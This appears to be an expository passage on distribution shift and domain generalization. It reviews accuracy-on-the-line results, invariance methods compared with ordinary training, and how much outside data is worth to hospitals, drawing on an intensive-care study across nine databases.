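Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line appears. Half of the patients are ill, and their d features have mean μ. Healthy patients have mean −μ, and every feature has standard deviation σ. At the target, the mean for ill patients becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, the mean for healthy patients is again the opposite, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Any linear classifier that does not depend on Δ then satisfies

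|Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose α/γ = 0.7, β/(γσ) = 2 and d = 100,000. A classifier with a source accuracy of 95 per cent has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 87.5 per cent. If Δ has a random direction, the actual target accuracy is within about 0.4 points of this with 95 per cent probability, because a random direction in so many dimensions is nearly orthogonal to the one the classifier uses. Minimax bounds also allow for a Δ chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier. In that case the value could fall to 1.15 − 2 = −0.85, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 20 per cent.

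Real shifts can be related to what a model has learned, and Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. The most relevant one for a clinic involves tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that detected tumours with 95 per cent accuracy on source slides ranged from about 50 per cent (chance level) to 95 per cent on target slides. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Much of this shift came from differences in how hospitals stain and image tissue.

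The linear relationship was also weak (R² = 0.44) when they added independent noise to every pixel of ordinary photographs. When the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference, because under it the linear relationship holds if the data's variation grows by the same proportion in every direction.

In tabular data, source and target accuracy were only weakly related wherever conditional shift was the main cause of the drop in accuracy. R² was at most 0.51 in those five settings, compared with 0.75 and 0.84 in the other two. The share of the drop due to conditional shift does not fully explain the differences in R², since the taxi data have the highest share but a higher R² than the accident data.

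Higher source accuracy can even go with lower target accuracy, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on several real data sets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Anyone who selects models by source accuracy on such data will miss the models that do best on the target. The coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimization are an artificial example, since relying on colour raises source accuracy and lowers target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative.

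An average over a whole target set can hide such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of target examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the target set. A model can therefore improve on average over the target set while getting worse on a large, recognizable part of it. Because the search was for failures, its results do not show that the same would happen at a typical new hospital.

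### Invariance methods compared with ordinary training

If unstable features often caused failures in practice, methods that discard them should beat ordinary training on the pooled sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this by comparing nine algorithms on seven image collections, each with several sources, under the same conditions and with three ways of choosing the training settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best methods available at the time on every collection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since a developer in this situation has no target labels to tune on.

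Later work has not overturned this result. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues as further evidence that well-tuned ordinary training is highly competitive on standard benchmarks. Kostin and colleagues add that on realistic data, ordinary training often does better than methods based on causal invariance, because the invariant features usually cannot be identified from the sources and may predict the target poorly.

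*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) discusses a further weakness of the benchmarks. Most networks in these tests start from pretrained weights, and the standard protocol does not restrict the pretraining data. If those data resemble the target, the target is not really new to the network, and the comparison partly measures the effect of pretraining.

Defenders of invariance methods reply that most benchmarks lack the shifts for which the methods were designed. For example, a classifier might learn to recognize cows by the grass around them (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*). If cows stand on grass in the target too, discarding this shortcut lowers accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions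 for a shift to expose such a shortcut. Under these conditions, target accuracy no longer rises in line with source accuracy. They found that it still did on most of the leading benchmarks.

Given this reply, a tie on those benchmarks does not refute the methods. But the reply is no reason for a clinic to expect a harmful reversal, and if most recorded shifts lack one, ordinary training may be the better default. The choice then depends on how much harm a rare reversal would do.

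Some methods do much better on benchmarks built around reversals. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method for learners with several labelled sources and very few unlabelled target examples. The method beat ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on birds with misleading backgrounds, 49.5 points on photographs of faces and 6.6 points on coloured digits. Most of the other adaptation methods it was compared with improved little on ordinary training, and some did worse. Several of them are designed to match the distributions of source and target inputs, which can align the backgrounds instead of the birds.

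The advantage can also depend on the amount of data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports the following target accuracies, in per cent, on a version of the coloured digits where shape is a more reliable guide to the label than in the original:

| Training images | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization | Training on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 |
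| 2,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

With 500 images, the invariance method gained 3 points, but both results varied by more than 2 points between random seeds. Removing the colour helped much more, though it requires knowing that colour is the problem. With 2,000 images, most of the differences disappeared.

Large pretrained models also use unreliable cues. In June 2025, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested large vision-language models on questions chosen to expose spurious correlations, and the best model scored 37.9 per cent. The score measures performance on difficult cases, not how often such models fail in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

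### How much outside data is worth to a hospital

The most direct evidence for the clinic's problem comes from intensive care. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The models predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and later blood levels of lactate and creatinine.

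For each target they compared three approaches as the number of local patients grew from 25 upwards:

- using a model trained only on the other databases
- refitting that model with local patients
- training only on local patients

The main models are collections of decision trees. Refitting keeps the rules each tree uses to divide patients into groups and updates only the prediction for each group, which takes fewer patients than learning the rules again. It works well if the same groupings are useful across hospitals but the risk within each group differs.

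With very few local patients, the outside model was best without any changes. With more, refitting was best, and with many, the outside data no longer helped. These thresholds varied widely between hospitals and tasks. For five of the six general databases, a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the outside model. Outside data stopped helping at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients.

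At a Chinese children's hospital, the outside data were worth only about 100 local patients for predicting the blood test results. The models for this target were trained almost entirely on adults, whose normal values differ from children's. The typical creatinine level in the hospital's data was a little over half that in the general databases.

Outside data was clearly worth some local patients at these hospitals, unlike at the coin-toss clinics, where it would be worth none. In the middle range, refitting did better than either data set alone, while a bound on the weak modulus guarantees only about as much as the better of the two can achieve. This suggests that the difference between hospitals is often simpler than the full prediction problem, as the models of small or structured differences assume. However, the gain could still be within the constant factors that the theory leaves out.

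One patient can supply many labelled examples, so the number of labels exceeds the number of patients. At the children's hospital, 100 patients correspond to about 230 labelled examples for creatinine and 1,000 for lactate. Hospitals record many of these outcomes automatically, whereas a clinic that needs a specialist to confirm each diagnosis would pay far more for the same amount of information. The upper thresholds are less certain for the smaller databases, because Londschien and colleagues had to extrapolate their curves beyond the number of patients available.

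They tested anchor regression and a version of it for decision trees on the same data. For creatinine, the tree version reduced the mean squared error on new databases by about 1 per cent for four targets and about 3 per cent for the children's hospital. For some targets, even such small improvements roughly doubled the number of patients a local model needed to match the improved model. The size of the gain depends on γ, which sets how large a shift the method guards against. Choosing γ by testing on each source database in turn usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual targets.

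Liu and colleagues found that the choice of target examples matters too. They trained income models on 20,000 Californians and added 250 people from Puerto Rico. Choosing all 250 from the group whose labels had changed most improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. Finding that group also required labelled target data, so the method used more than 250 labels in total. Using target labels to choose among trained models also helped tree ensembles and robust training considerably. Three selection rules that used only source data performed about equally.

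### From recorded shifts to future ones

All of these studies use shifts for which comparable labeled data already existed from both source and target, so a clinic that keeps few electronic records or rarely confirms a diagnosis is unlikely to appear in any of them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also questions whether dividing data by source or by a recorded attribute reproduces real conditions, since other divisions of the same data may produce larger and harder shifts.

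The choice of shifts affects the conclusions. Liu and colleagues first examined five common benchmarks that compare demographic groups, for example by training on white men and testing on non-white women. A model trained on the source group did almost as well on the target group as the best model trained for that group. When they instead compared states, cities and years, conditional shift was the main cause of failure. Their 169 pairs come from only a few tasks in economics and transport, with none in medicine. Because the tasks are few and many pairs share a source state, the pairs provide much less evidence than 169 independent cases would.

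The intensive-care study covers the right field, but nine databases are a small sample. Even if they were random draws from all hospitals and some method had helped in every one, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it helps in at least 72 per cent of hospitals, because at a rate of 0.72 nine successes in a row still have a probability of about 0.05. In fact, most of the databases come from large or well-equipped institutions that share their data, so they are not random draws.

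A clinic cannot reliably tell from unlabelled records which of the recorded cases it resembles. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared methods that estimate a model's target accuracy without target labels. Most did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts.
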